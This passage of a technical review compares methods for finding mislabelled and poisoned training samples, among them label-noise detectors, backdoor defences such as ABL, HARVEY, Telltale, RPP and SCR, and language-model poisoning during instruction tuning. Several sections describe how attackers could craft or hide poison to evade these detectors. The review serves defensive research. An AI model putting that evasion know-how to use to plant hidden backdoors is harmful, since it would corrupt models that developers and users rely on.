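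They trained models for 150 epochs on the skin photographs, retinal images and prostate tissue, with wrong labels for 10% to 50% of the images. Besides symmetric noise, they used a more realistic kind that copies the mistakes of a trained classifier. With the realistic noise, the F1 score rose from 0.48 at 10% wrong labels to 0.80 at 50% on skin images, and from 0.73 to 0.82 on prostate tissue. At these two rates, the area under the margin reached 0.43 and 0.71 on skin images, and 0.61 and 0.77 on prostate tissue. It was the best of ten older methods in 22 of the 30 combinations of dataset, noise type and noise rate.

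The F1 score rises with the noise rate partly because it depends on the share of wrong labels. When half the labels are wrong, a detector that flags every sample has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. When 10% are wrong, the same detector scores 0.18. The score of 0.82 on prostate tissue is therefore less impressive than it looks. At that setting, the method also flagged 14% to 26% of the correctly labelled samples in each class.

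The table shows how the F1 score on prostate tissue, with half the labels wrong, depends on the epochs included.

| Epochs | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 1–150 (whole run) | 0.82 |
| 1–75 | 0.76 |
| 1–50 | 0.75 |
| 21–70 | 0.51 |
| 41–90 | 0.50 |
| 61–110 | 0.51 |
| 81–130 | 0.54 |
| 101–150 | 0.57 |

Most of the useful signal seems to lie in the first 20 epochs. The first third of the run gives more than 90% of the full F1 score, while every later window of the same length does worse than flagging every sample. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the score needs the whole run. The threshold may explain part of the drop in the later windows, since a single measurement at the middle epoch reached 0.67, well above the windows around it. Using only the early epochs lowered F1 more on the retinal images, where the first 75 epochs gave 0.36 at 10% wrong labels and the whole run gave 0.47.

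Xu and Wu's experiments with Dynamic Influence Tracker are the main evidence for measuring a sample's contribution late in training. Their method estimates how the loss on test images would have changed between two chosen points in training without a given sample. It tracks the sample's effect step by step, so it can score the sample over any part of a run. Unlike the area under the margin and signed entropy, it needs trusted samples.

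The experiments used three kinds of model, trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens on about 255 images, with between 5% and 20% of the labels flipped. The number of lowest-scoring samples flagged was equal to the number of flipped labels, so precision and detection rate are the same. The table gives the detection rate with 20% of the labels flipped, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | First epoch | Middle epoch | Last epoch | Whole run |
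|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94% | 91% | 84% | 95% |
| Small fully connected network | 87% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Convolutional network | 81% | 92% | 95% | 91% |

Only the results for the convolutional network support the claim that using the convergence period works better than using the whole run. The gain of about five percentage points is smaller than the variation between runs, and the results for logistic regression show the opposite. The variation is also uncertain, because in 11 of the paper's 12 rows the standard deviation for the last epoch is identical to the one for retraining without each sample, which looks like a copying error.

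For the convolutional network, scores from the first epoch were clearly worse than those from the last, but they still found four fifths of the wrong labels. Xu and Wu also applied classical influence functions to the finished models, which found 61% with the convolutional network and 44% with the small one. A score computed from the training process can therefore find more wrong labels after one epoch than a score computed only from the finished model.

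Their other result against reading influence early, the weak correlation between early and late influence, also varies with the data. They ranked the samples by influence in each stage and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between early and late rankings was only 0.15 to 0.18 on the handwritten digits, but 0.40 to 0.78 on census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten letters. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the early ranking agreed better than the late one with the ranking by total influence over the whole run, partly because influence is largest early on and so the early stage contributes most to the total.

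### Wrong labels that networks learn early

A more serious objection to selection methods based on learning speed is that some wrong labels are easy to learn. These methods keep the samples that a network fits first, on the assumption that their labels are correct. Yuan and colleagues found that the mislabelled samples kept this way do the most damage.

In one experiment, researchers gave wrong labels to 40% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, using instance-dependent noise. They trained a network on these images and recorded when it learned each sample, defined as the first time it predicted the assigned label in two consecutive epochs. They divided the 20,000 mislabelled images into five groups of 4,000, from the earliest learned to the latest, and combined each group with the 30,000 clean images. All five training sets therefore had the same share of wrong labels, about 12%. Networks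 trained from scratch on the set with the earliest-learned errors had the lowest test accuracy. The result was similar on CIFAR-100.

These early-learned errors, which Yuan and colleagues call mislabelled easy examples, resemble the class they are wrongly assigned to. One is an image of an aeroplane against a large expanse of sea, labelled "ship". To measure the resemblance, Yuan and colleagues compared the network's internal representation of each image, early in training, with the centres of its true class and its assigned class. They found that 53.8% of the early-learned errors were closer to the assigned class, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled images. The aeroplane's label thus reinforces what the network is learning from real ships, and the network picks up the false rule that sea means ship while it is still forming its basic features.

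In an influence-function analysis, the first 4,000 errors the network learned also did more harm than the last 4,000. Their average harm to the loss on clean validation images was 4.96, compared with 3.01 for the last 4,000. A contribution score could therefore catch errors that a detector based on learning speed misses. But early in a run, the gradient of an aeroplane labelled as a ship may resemble those of real ships and lower the loss on ships in the validation set, so its early score could also be misleading. Yuan and colleagues did not test the influence scores as a detector.

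Their remedy, Early Cutting, uses a later model to check the choices of an earlier one:

1. Train a network on the noisy data and keep the samples it learns earliest. With 40% wrong labels, the first round keeps about 84% of the data.
2. Continue training until the network begins to overfit, then use this later network to re-examine the earliest-learned two thirds of the kept samples.
3. Remove any sample that has a loss in the top 10%, a prediction confidence in the top 20%, and a loss that hardly changes when the image changes slightly (the bottom 20% on this measure).
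4. Do this for three rounds, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

A high loss and high confidence together mean that the later network firmly predicts a class other than the label. This happens with the aeroplane once the network has learned to recognise aeroplanes against any background. The third condition helps exclude samples that are merely difficult. The method will also remove some correctly labelled samples, but Yuan and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because easy samples tend to have many near-equivalents.

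On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, 12.5% of the samples selected by learning speed alone were mislabelled, and test accuracy was 83.1%. Early Cutting removed a further 300 samples, 91% of them mislabelled, and raised accuracy to 84.3%. With symmetric noise, it removed 98 samples, only 56% of them mislabelled, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The paper doesn't report variation between runs for this comparison, so the smaller gain may be due to chance. The complete system reached 90.8% accuracy with instance-dependent noise, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training. Early Cutting accounts for only part of that gain because the system also includes other techniques, such as a pair of networks that learn from each other's predictions.

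Early Cutting saves much less computation than early detection is meant to, because every round requires training until overfitting begins. Yuan and colleagues also warn that it may remove correctly labelled samples of rare classes when the data is very noisy or unbalanced.

### Why hard but correct samples look mislabelled

The opposite error is to flag a correctly labelled sample because it is hard to learn. Until the model learns to recognise such a sample, its loss can be as high as that of a mislabelled sample. For example, early melanomas can look like harmless moles, and Li and colleagues found that the entropy of a difficult mole image followed almost the same course as that of a mislabelled one.

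The sign in their score helps because predictions for a hard sample tend to match the label eventually, while predictions for a mislabelled one mostly continue to differ from it. Removing the sign lowered the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.66 on prostate tissue with half the labels wrong. But this difference between hard and mislabelled samples takes time to appear, which is a disadvantage for a detector that stops early.

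In *Radial-Angular Geometry for Reliable Update Diagnosis in Noisy-Label Learning*, Peng, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a network for five epochs of a 30-epoch run, then compared mislabelled samples with the 20% of correctly labelled samples that had the highest loss. Loss separated the two groups no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.503. The size of the gradient in the network's last layer separated them much better, with an AUC of 0.823.

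The last layer turns a list of features $h$ into a probability for each class. With $p$ for the list of probabilities and $e_y$ for a list that has a 1 at the assigned label and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of this layer is

$$g_{\text{label}} = (p - e_y)\, h^{\top}$$

The size of a sample's last-layer gradient is the length of $p - e_y$ times the length of the feature vector $h$. The length of $p - e_y$ reflects the prediction error, much as the loss does, but the length of $h$ adds information that the loss doesn't contain, since two samples with the same loss can have feature vectors of different lengths.

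A large gradient can still be useful, however, if it comes from a hard sample with the right label. Peng and colleagues therefore compare its direction with a reference. They keep a second network, called a teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the main network's past parameters. If $q$ is the teacher's list of probabilities, the reference gradient is $(p - q)\, h^{\top}$, the gradient that training would produce if the teacher's output were the label. The conflict between the two is

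$$C = 1 - \cos(g_{\text{label}}, g_{\text{reference}})$$

which is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose two images are both labelled "dog", and the network gives each probabilities of 0.3 for dog, 0.5 for bird and 0.2 for cat. If their features are equally strong, they have the same loss and the same gradient size.

| | Teacher's probabilities (dog, bird, cat) | Conflict |
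|---|---|---|
| Unusual dog, correctly labelled | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Bird, labelled "dog" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.82 |

When a dog is labelled "dog", the label and the teacher both push the network towards "dog". When a bird is mislabelled "dog", the teacher pushes towards "bird" instead. Comparing the two pushes resembles computing a contribution score with the teacher's gradient in place of the validation gradient, so it needs no trusted data. But the comparison is only as reliable as the teacher, which has learned from the same wrong labels.

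The radial-angular method starts scoring after the five warm-up epochs and updates its scores until the end of the run, so it does not rely on an early window alone. Direction makes up 80% of the score and relative gradient size makes up 20%. The method keeps suspect samples but reduces the weight of their labels and trains the network more on the teacher's output.

Peng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise of 20% to 80% and asymmetric noise of 40%, and on two datasets with natural label errors. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.5% accuracy with 20% symmetric noise and 86.9% with 80%, compared with 90.4% and 80.7% for the best competing method. Adding direction to a version that already used the teacher and the gradient size raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The paper plots how direction affects the separation of hard and mislabelled samples but doesn't report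 an AUC for it.

The short runs may also have lowered the competing methods' results. Early Cutting reached 87.9% here with 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, while Yuan and colleagues reported 93.8% after 300 epochs. The comparison is more useful for choosing a method for a short run than for ranking the methods at their best.

The method wrongly flagged 16% of hard but correct samples, compared with 22% for gradient size alone. With only a fifth of the training data, the method lost this advantage, wrongly flagging 49% compared with 46% for gradient size alone. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a less stable teacher.

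### From label errors to deliberate poison

An attacker who flips labels at random produces symmetric noise, so the experiments above apply directly to that attack. They also suggest that more systematic errors are harder to find. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, the data Yuan and colleagues selected by learning speed still had 4.6% wrong labels when the noise was symmetric and 12.5% when it depended on the image. The bird example shows one reason. If all 400 wrong labels were "dog", they would push the network in a single direction against the 600 correct ones, instead of in nine directions. Peng and colleagues report a similar weakness under extreme asymmetric noise, where the gradients of wrong labels begin to align with the teacher's.

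Xu and Wu's largest experiment comes closest to a deliberate label-flipping attack, because all the mislabelled samples came from one class and were given the same wrong label. They changed the labels of 100 to 300 photographs of bramblings (a kind of finch) to "daisy", then fine-tuned a pretrained vision model with 86 million parameters for one epoch on photographs of bramblings and daisies. They then scored 1,000 samples, including all the flipped ones. Dynamic Influence Tracker found between 98% and 99.7% of the flipped samples. This is a strong result from a very short window of training, but the task was easy because finches look nothing like daisies and a pretrained model already has features that separate them.

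An attacker would avoid such obvious errors. Even when mislabelled easy examples arise by chance in ordinary noise, they get past selection by learning speed. An attacker could produce them deliberately by finding images of aeroplanes over the sea and labelling them "ship". None of the experiments described here included an attacker who chose samples this way, so the detection rates apply only to errors that were not designed to escape the detector.

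Some poison is correctly labelled, such as the altered fish images in the feature-collision attack. The area under the margin and signed entropy detect disagreement between a sample's label and what the model has learned from similar samples, and correctly labelled poison may show no such disagreement. Poison with an easily learned pattern could even score as especially clean.

Poisoned samples can also be much rarer than the mislabelled samples in these experiments, which made up at least 5% of the training data and usually far more. Suppose a detector finds every poisoned sample but also flags 20% of clean ones, roughly the false positive rate of the signed entropy integral on prostate tissue. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, fewer than one in twenty flagged samples will be poisoned.

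## Experiments with backdoors and targeted poison

A network usually fits a mislabelled sample late, because similar samples with correct labels contradict it. Backdoored samples instead reinforce one another. Suppose an attacker adds the same small patch to 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and labels them all "aeroplane". The images show birds, trucks, frogs and other things, but the patch always appears with the same label. A network can learn that link from a few pixels, long before it can distinguish cats from dogs. Many detectors for image classifiers therefore flag the samples that a network learns fastest, whereas detectors for label errors flag those it learns late.

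Evidence from language models, by contrast, suggests that they learn poison late. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, the "James Bond" attack succeeded 21.4% of the time after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. The order of learning matters to a developer because, if a model learns the poison last, the samples it learns fastest will be clean.

### Isolating the samples a network learns fastest

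Li, Lyu and colleagues based a defence on fast learning in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), usually shortened to ABL. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reran it with these steps:

1. Train on the whole dataset for 20 epochs with a modified loss.
2. Set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Continue training on the remaining samples.
4. Train for five more epochs to raise the loss on the isolated samples, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the label.

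If $\ell$ is a sample's ordinary loss and $\gamma$ is a fixed level, the modified loss is

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma) \cdot \ell$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, training lowers a sample's loss as usual when it is 0.8, but raises it when it is 0.3. The losses of clean samples tend to hover around 0.5, while the network learns poisoned samples so easily that their losses stay low.

ABL was designed to weaken a backdoor, not to find every poisoned sample. If 10% of the data is poisoned, the isolated 1% can contain at most a tenth of the poison. The right value of $\gamma$ also depends on the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values and reported the best result, which a developer who doesn't know the attack could not do.

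*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used ABL's losses as a detector and tested it on ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows six of them.

| Attack | Trigger | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed visible pattern | 86.4% | 3.9% |
| Blend | Faint picture over the whole image | 90.2% | 10.3% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 78.6% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | Invisible pattern, different in each image | 52.8% | 3.5% |
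| Sleeper Agent | Optimised alteration, labels unchanged | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Narcissus | Optimised alteration, labels unchanged | 1.8% | 2.8% |

ABL finds most of the poison when the trigger is a simple pattern. Against the Narcissus attack, it flags a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones, so its ranking is worse than chance.

These figures are for classes of equal size. When the attacker targeted a class with twice as many images as each of the others, the detection rate for BadNets fell to 23.6%. With ten times as many, the rate was zero. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of poisoned samples that ABL isolates, often only two or three.

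### Training a model to recognise the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, HARVEY, uses the same signal but does not rely on a single early ranking. After ordinary training, some clean samples have losses as low as those of poisoned samples, so no fixed cutoff separates the two groups. But the samples with the lowest loss are mostly poisoned. HARVEY uses them to train a model that learns the backdoor well and little else, then sorts the data with that model.

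1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the samples with the lowest loss as suspect, and discard the network.
2. Start a new network, called the reference model. Train it on the suspect samples for ten epochs, then train it for one epoch to unlearn the samples presumed clean.
3. Sort the whole dataset again with the reference model. Use the half of the flagged samples with the lowest loss for the next round, with a few samples added so that every class is represented. Do this for 20 rounds.
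4. By the last round, the reference model also flags most clean images of the attacker's target class. Use the reference model from the first round, which still recognises ordinary images, to rescue them.
5. Train the final model from scratch on everything that remains.

The method sorts samples by reverse cross-entropy. If $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the assigned label, and $C$ is a constant, this loss is

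$$\ell_{\text{RCE}} = C(1 - p_y)$$

This loss runs from 0 to $C$, so a cutoff at $C/2$ flags any sample whose label has a probability above one half. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that it separates poisoned and clean samples better than ordinary cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$. But both losses fall as $p_y$ rises, so for a given model they rank the samples in the same order. The practical advantage is the natural cutoff. In the comparison, Zhao and Wressnegger applied a threshold of 5.0 to ordinary cross-entropy, which flags every sample whose label has a probability above 0.7%. This would flag many clean samples, which probably explains why the final model lost 3 to 10 points of accuracy.

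Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks, mostly with 10% of the training images poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, HARVEY found 99.7% of the poisoned images on average, with a precision of 66%. It found all 5,000 images poisoned with the BadNets patch, but also flagged about 4,000 clean ones. The final models averaged 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% without a defence, and the attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time instead of nearly always. With ABL, the attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about five points.

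An attacker who knows how HARVEY works could hide the poison among other samples that are easy to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger simulated this by filling part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image. HARVEY then flagged more clean samples by mistake, and accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, but the attacks still succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Although the method relies on an early signal, it doesn't save most of a training run. On CIFAR-10, sorting the data took 0.53 hours, about as long as an ordinary training run (0.52 hours), and the final training took another 0.42 hours. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, sorting took 3.17 hours and an ordinary run took 3.19 hours.

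### When a model learns the poison later

HARVEY's first step assumes that most poisoned samples are in the half with the lower loss. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues compared the loss of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images over whole training runs and found attacks for which this assumption is false.

With a universal backdoor, which works on any image that contains the trigger, the poisoned images always had a lower loss than clean images. With a partial backdoor, which works only on images of one chosen class, the two loss curves overlapped and the poisoned loss was often higher. With Narcissus, the poisoned loss was higher throughout the run. Networks can therefore learn image backdoors slowly too, so the contrast between fast poison in images and slow poison in text is too simple.

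Comparing universal and partial backdoors is the clearest test of what makes the difference, because both used the same trigger, a white square in the corner. To create the partial version, the attacker also adds the square to images of other classes without changing their labels. In Gao and colleagues' main test of this attack, 1% of the training images were aeroplanes with the square and the label "automobile", and another 2% were other images with the square and their original labels. Two thirds of the images with a square were therefore exceptions to the rule that a square means "automobile", so the network had to learn to recognise aeroplanes before it could learn the backdoor.

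The James Bond attack may be slow for a similar reason. The model has to connect a phrase with a wrong judgement about the text around it, which is a less direct rule than linking a patch to a class. But *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* measured how often the attack worked on new inputs, while ABL ranks training samples by loss. A model could fit the poisoned training examples before the trigger worked reliably elsewhere, so a success rate of 21.4% doesn't prove that those examples had a high loss after two epochs.

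The share of poisoned data is another possible explanation, since fewer poisoned samples give the model fewer opportunities to learn the rule. Narcissus fits this explanation because it poisoned only 25 of 50,000 images, but it also used a different kind of trigger and left the labels correct, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered. Gao and colleagues varied the share of BadNets images from 0.5% to 5%, but they did so to test their detector, not to compare how fast the network learned the poison.

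Pretraining probably matters too, because a language model already has most of the knowledge it needs when instruction tuning begins. After two epochs, the model in the James Bond experiment had largely learned the ordinary tasks, while the attack still failed about four times in five. An image classifier trained from scratch has to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor, and a patch is easier to learn than the appearance of a dog. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to what counts as early in training. For example, ABL's 20-epoch window would cover the entire ten-epoch language-model run.

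DBD, a 2022 defence that Zhao and Wressnegger included in their comparison, provides indirect evidence on pretraining. It first trains a network on the images without their labels for 1,000 epochs to learn general visual features, then trains only the last layer with labels for ten epochs. According to Zhao and Wressnegger, after this pretraining the network learns clean samples faster than poisoned ones. DBD therefore treats the half of the data with the *higher* loss as suspect.

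If poisoned and clean samples were equally easy to fit, the poison would split evenly between the low-loss and high-loss halves. The table shows how much of it was in the high-loss half for the two kinds of ResNet tested.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Trojan (small optimised patch) | 55.6% | 99.7% | 1.8% |
| Blend | 41.9% | 60.3% | 0.4% |
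| CLB (labels unchanged) | 50.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| IAB (different pattern in each image) | 42.1% | 71.6% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 85.8% | 99.8% | 4.1% |

Pretraining reversed the usual order for traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 it reversed the order for only two or three of the attacks, and on Tiny ImageNet almost all the poison still had the lower loss. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the Tiny ImageNet result to the difficulty of learning good features from that dataset. If they are right, the order depends on how well the model can already do the ordinary task when training on the labels begins, and a strong language model should learn clean examples first. However, the pattern is not consistent, since with a smaller network on the traffic signs, the figure for BadNets fell from 100% to 14.8%.

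None of these experiments varies only the pretraining while keeping the trigger, the share of poison and the model fixed. Gao and colleagues show that the kind of backdoor can change whether poisoned samples have lower or higher loss than clean ones. It is plausible, but not yet shown, that pretraining and the share of poison also matter. A developer who doesn't know the attack therefore can't assume that either low or high loss indicates poison. HARVEY's tests don't settle this, since they included neither a partial backdoor nor Narcissus.

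### Looking for isolated gradients

Targeted poisoning has no trigger for the network to learn as a shortcut. In the earlier example, where the attacker wants the model to mistake a dog for a fish, the altered fish images work because their gradients resemble the gradient the dog image would have if it were labeled "fish".

*Not All Poisons Are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) builds on a weakness of this attack. The attacker can change each image only slightly, so only some of the altered images have a gradient close enough to the target's to do harm. The gradients of these effective images move away from those of the rest of their class. For example, if most fish images have gradients near (1, 0), an effective poisoned fish image might have one near (−0.5, 0.9), with no other fish gradients nearby.

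During training, the method groups the samples in each class by their gradients and drops those with no close neighbours. It repeats this because the gradients change as the model does. Unlike detectors that start from one affected test input, it doesn't require the developer to know the target. But it can also drop a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual fish if few other samples have similar gradients. The method is also less suited to a BadNets attack, in which thousands of images share a patch and a label, because their gradients are likely to resemble one another and form a separate group.

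### Reading the end of the loss curve

Gao and colleagues' detector, Telltale, records every sample's loss after each epoch and looks for curves with an unusual shape, so it doesn't have to assume that poisoned samples have a high or low loss. It doesn't need trusted samples to define what is normal, although it uses the validation loss to tell when the model has converged.

1. Train the model normally until its validation loss levels off, then continue for a set number of epochs. Discard all the losses from before that point.
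2. Compress each remaining curve into a shorter list of numbers with a small neural network.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the list as a combination of waves of different frequencies. Keep both the strength of each wave and its position.
4. Group the samples with a clustering method that can leave outliers ungrouped, and flag the outliers.

The transform brings out patterns such as small, regular fluctuations, which are hard to see in the loss itself. When Gao and colleagues left it out, the detection rate fell to 83.3% and the false positive rate rose to 40.1%.

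Telltale is not an early detector, and its results improve when it ignores the early epochs. The next table compares its results from the whole run with those from the epochs after convergence. False positive rates are in brackets.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Epochs kept | Whole run | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, universal | 93–120 | 90.2% (2.13%) | 99.9% (0.17%) |
| BadNets, partial | 86–120 | 89.0% (2.52%) | 97.3% (0.27%) |
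| Narcissus | 378–400 | 84.0% (4.34%) | 96.0% (0.61%) |

This is the opposite of the pattern for label errors, where Li and colleagues' signed entropy score lost most of its accuracy without the first 20 epochs. Early in a run, every sample's loss is falling and fluctuating, which may hide the differences Telltale uses. The losses of poisoned samples varied more from epoch to epoch with the partial backdoor than with the universal one before about the 50th epoch, but less after convergence. The table has no results for the early epochs alone, so it doesn't show how much a detector could learn from them.

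When poison is rare, even a low false positive rate gives poor precision. With Narcissus, Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images but also flagged about 300 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.61%, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned. Removing 300 images from 50,000 would hardly harm the model, but the flags would be weak evidence against whoever supplied the data.

According to the paper's abstract, the detection rate is at least 95.52% and the false positive rate is at most 0.61% in all evaluations. But its experiments include a detection rate of 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits and a false positive rate of 1.24% on a clean version of CIFAR-10. These are still good results. On the same clean data, ASSET, a competing detector, flagged 37% of the images, even though it had access to trusted samples.

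Some of the 67 poisoned WaNet images that Telltale missed may not matter, because the backdoored model did not assign 40 of them to the attacker's class. As in *Not All Poisons Are Created Equal*, some poisoned samples had little or no effect on the model.

### How detection changes as the backdoor forms

Lin and colleagues' detector, RPP, tests how the trained model responds to a sample instead of recording how the model learned it. They observed that random noise usually changes a model's prediction more for a clean image than for a triggered one. The prediction for a clean image of a bird depends on many features that noise can easily disrupt, while a learned trigger keeps pushing the prediction towards the same class.

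RPP adds random noise to each image several times and measures how much the prediction changes. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, and $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_J$ are the random noise patterns, the score is

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_k \left| p_k(x) - p_k(x + \epsilon_j) \right|$$

Suppose the model gives a clean image of a bird a probability of 0.90 for "bird", and three different noise patterns lower it to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. If no other class changes by more, the score is the average of the drops 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, which is 0.35. A triggered image might start at 0.99 and fall only to 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, for a score of 0.02. RPP flags images with low scores. To set the cutoff, it scores 100 trusted images and takes the sixth-lowest value, so about 6% of clean images should fall at or below it.

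Lin and colleagues tested RPP on checkpoints saved after 20, 50 and 100 epochs of a CIFAR-10 run with a BadNets attack. They repeated the test with datasets in which the largest class had 2, 10, 100 or 200 times as many images as the smallest.

| Class ratio | Epochs | Attack success | AUC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 20 | 82.9% | 0.892 | 88.1% | 9.8% |
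| | 50 | 93.7% | 0.925 | 96.0% | 6.3% |
| | 100 | 98.8% | 0.996 | 98.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 83.9% | 0.904 | 86.8% | 8.9% |
| | 50 | 95.8% | 0.952 | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| | 100 | 99.9% | 0.992 | 96.8% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 20 | 86.7% | 0.918 | 87.4% | 8.2% |
| | 50 | 96.8% | 0.963 | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| | 100 | 99.9% | 0.963 | 96.2% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 83.0% | 0.722 | 81.3% | 14.0% |
| | 50 | 96.9% | 0.820 | 93.6% | 13.2% |
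| | 100 | 100% | 0.858 | 99.7% | 13.7% |
| 200 | 20 | 84.6% | 0.630 | 72.2% | 14.4% |
| | 50 | 94.2% | 0.783 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| | 100 | 100% | 0.802 | 84.3% | 15.4% |

The detection rate rises with training in every dataset, because RPP depends on the backdoor. Until the model links the trigger to the target class, it classifies a poisoned image by its ordinary features, which noise disturbs as much as those of any clean image. The poisoned image becomes unusually stable under noise only after the model has learned that link. A detector like RPP therefore gets a signal only once the damage has begun, whereas the signal from a label error fades as the model memorises the wrong label. Lin and colleagues say that RPP is meant for models that have already learned the backdoor.

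Most of the increase comes between epochs 20 and 50. With balanced classes, waiting until epoch 50 raises the detection rate by about eight points, and the second half of the run adds only 2.5 more. At epoch 20, a fifth of the way through the run, RPP already finds 88% of the poison. The attack also succeeds 83% of the time by then, so the model learned this backdoor quickly. The test doesn't cover the period before epoch 20, which ABL uses.

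Early flags are less precise, however. If 1% of the balanced training set were poisoned, about 8% of the images flagged at epoch 20 would be poisoned, compared with about 18% of those flagged at epoch 100. A developer could still remove all the flagged images, but doing so at epoch 20 would also remove a tenth of the clean data.

The AUC column may not measure the detector's performance. The paper also reports AUC for attacks with no detector involved, where it can only measure how well the model classifies images. The figures for a class ratio of 100 also don't fit a detection AUC. A detector that finds 99.7% of the poison with a false positive rate of 13.7% must have an AUC of at least about 0.860, but the table gives 0.858. The detection and false positive rates are therefore safer to rely on.

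The false positive rates also exceed the theoretical limit in 13 of the 15 rows. With the paper's usual settings, the limit from its theorem is about 6%. The theorem assumes that the trusted images and the clean training images come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when the trusted set is balanced and the training set is not, but that can't explain the 9.8% rate at epoch 20 with balanced classes.

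An attacker can also weaken the signal. In one test, Lin and colleagues added noise to the trigger in a fifth of the poisoned images and kept the correct labels on those images. RPP then detected 90.0% of the poisoned images with balanced classes and 59.7% with a class ratio of 200.

### Searching a fully trained model

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a classifier on the suspect data, letting it learn any backdoor, and only then search its internal representations for poison. Their results give an idea of what a developer might give up by looking for poison only early in training.

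SCR needs 30 trusted images of each class. For each suspect image, it finds the weighted mixture of trusted images from the same class whose features are closest to the suspect's, then subtracts that mixture. For a photograph of a small white bird against the sky, a mixture of other white birds and birds in flight might match most of the features, so little would remain. If the image also contains a trigger, the mixture can't match the trigger's effect on the features, so that effect should remain after the subtraction.

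A clean image of an unusual bird can also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for remainders that point in the same direction in many images of one class. It measures this common shift in every class. In any class where the shift is exceptionally strong, it flags the images that lie furthest along it. Using the size of the remainder instead of its direction lowered the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 70.2%.

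The tests covered up to twelve attacks on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Average detection rate | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 0.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.23% |

SCR flagged nothing on the unpoisoned versions of these datasets. For a BadNets attack on 1% of CIFAR-10, it found 98.2% of the poison with a false positive rate of 1.02%, so about half of the flagged images were poisoned. At the same rate of poisoning, RPP's results after 20 epochs would mean that about 8% of the flagged images were poisoned. This comparison is only rough because the two experiments used different settings and amounts of trusted data.

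The main tests included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, which excluded Narcissus. SCR also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, which makes that class stand out. Without the step that selects suspicious classes, the average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. The trusted data can also be a burden, since 30 images for each of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes come to 6,000.

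After removing the flagged images, Yang and colleagues trained new models from scratch, and the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. A developer who follows this procedure has to train one model to find the poison and another to use.

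## Experiments with untargeted poison, and why waiting for convergence fails

Untargeted poison lowers a model's performance on ordinary inputs, so a developer will usually notice that something is wrong. Finding the responsible samples is harder. Telltale and SCR, two of the most accurate backdoor detectors, wait until the model has learned its training data. The argument that waiting fails against untargeted poison has four steps:

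1. Many detectors need either a backdoor that the model has learned or an input that the attack affects. Untargeted poison provides neither.
2. Influence functions assume that training has reached an optimum, and a run that the poison has disrupted may never reach one.
3. If the run does converge, the model has fitted the poison. The poisoned samples then have a loss and a gradient close to zero, so a late score has little to measure.
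4. By then, the validation loss comes from a damaged model, which makes it a poor standard for judging samples.

Steps 2 and 3 describe different attacks. In step 2 the poison keeps training from converging, while in step 3 the model has fitted the poison. Researchers have proved part of step 3 and measured parts of steps 1, 3 and 4. Step 2 is plausible for attacks on training data but has not been demonstrated.

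### Detectors that need a victim or a trigger

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished model and one input that the model gets wrong because of the poison, such as a stop sign it classifies as a speed limit sign. The method uses influence functions to estimate how much each training sample contributed to that output. It then blurs, rotates or recolours the image, pairs it with a random label, and calculates the influence again. These changes break the link between the poison and the output, so the influence of the poisoned samples collapses, while the influence of clean samples follows no clear trend. The method flags the samples whose influence drops sharply under nearly all the changes.

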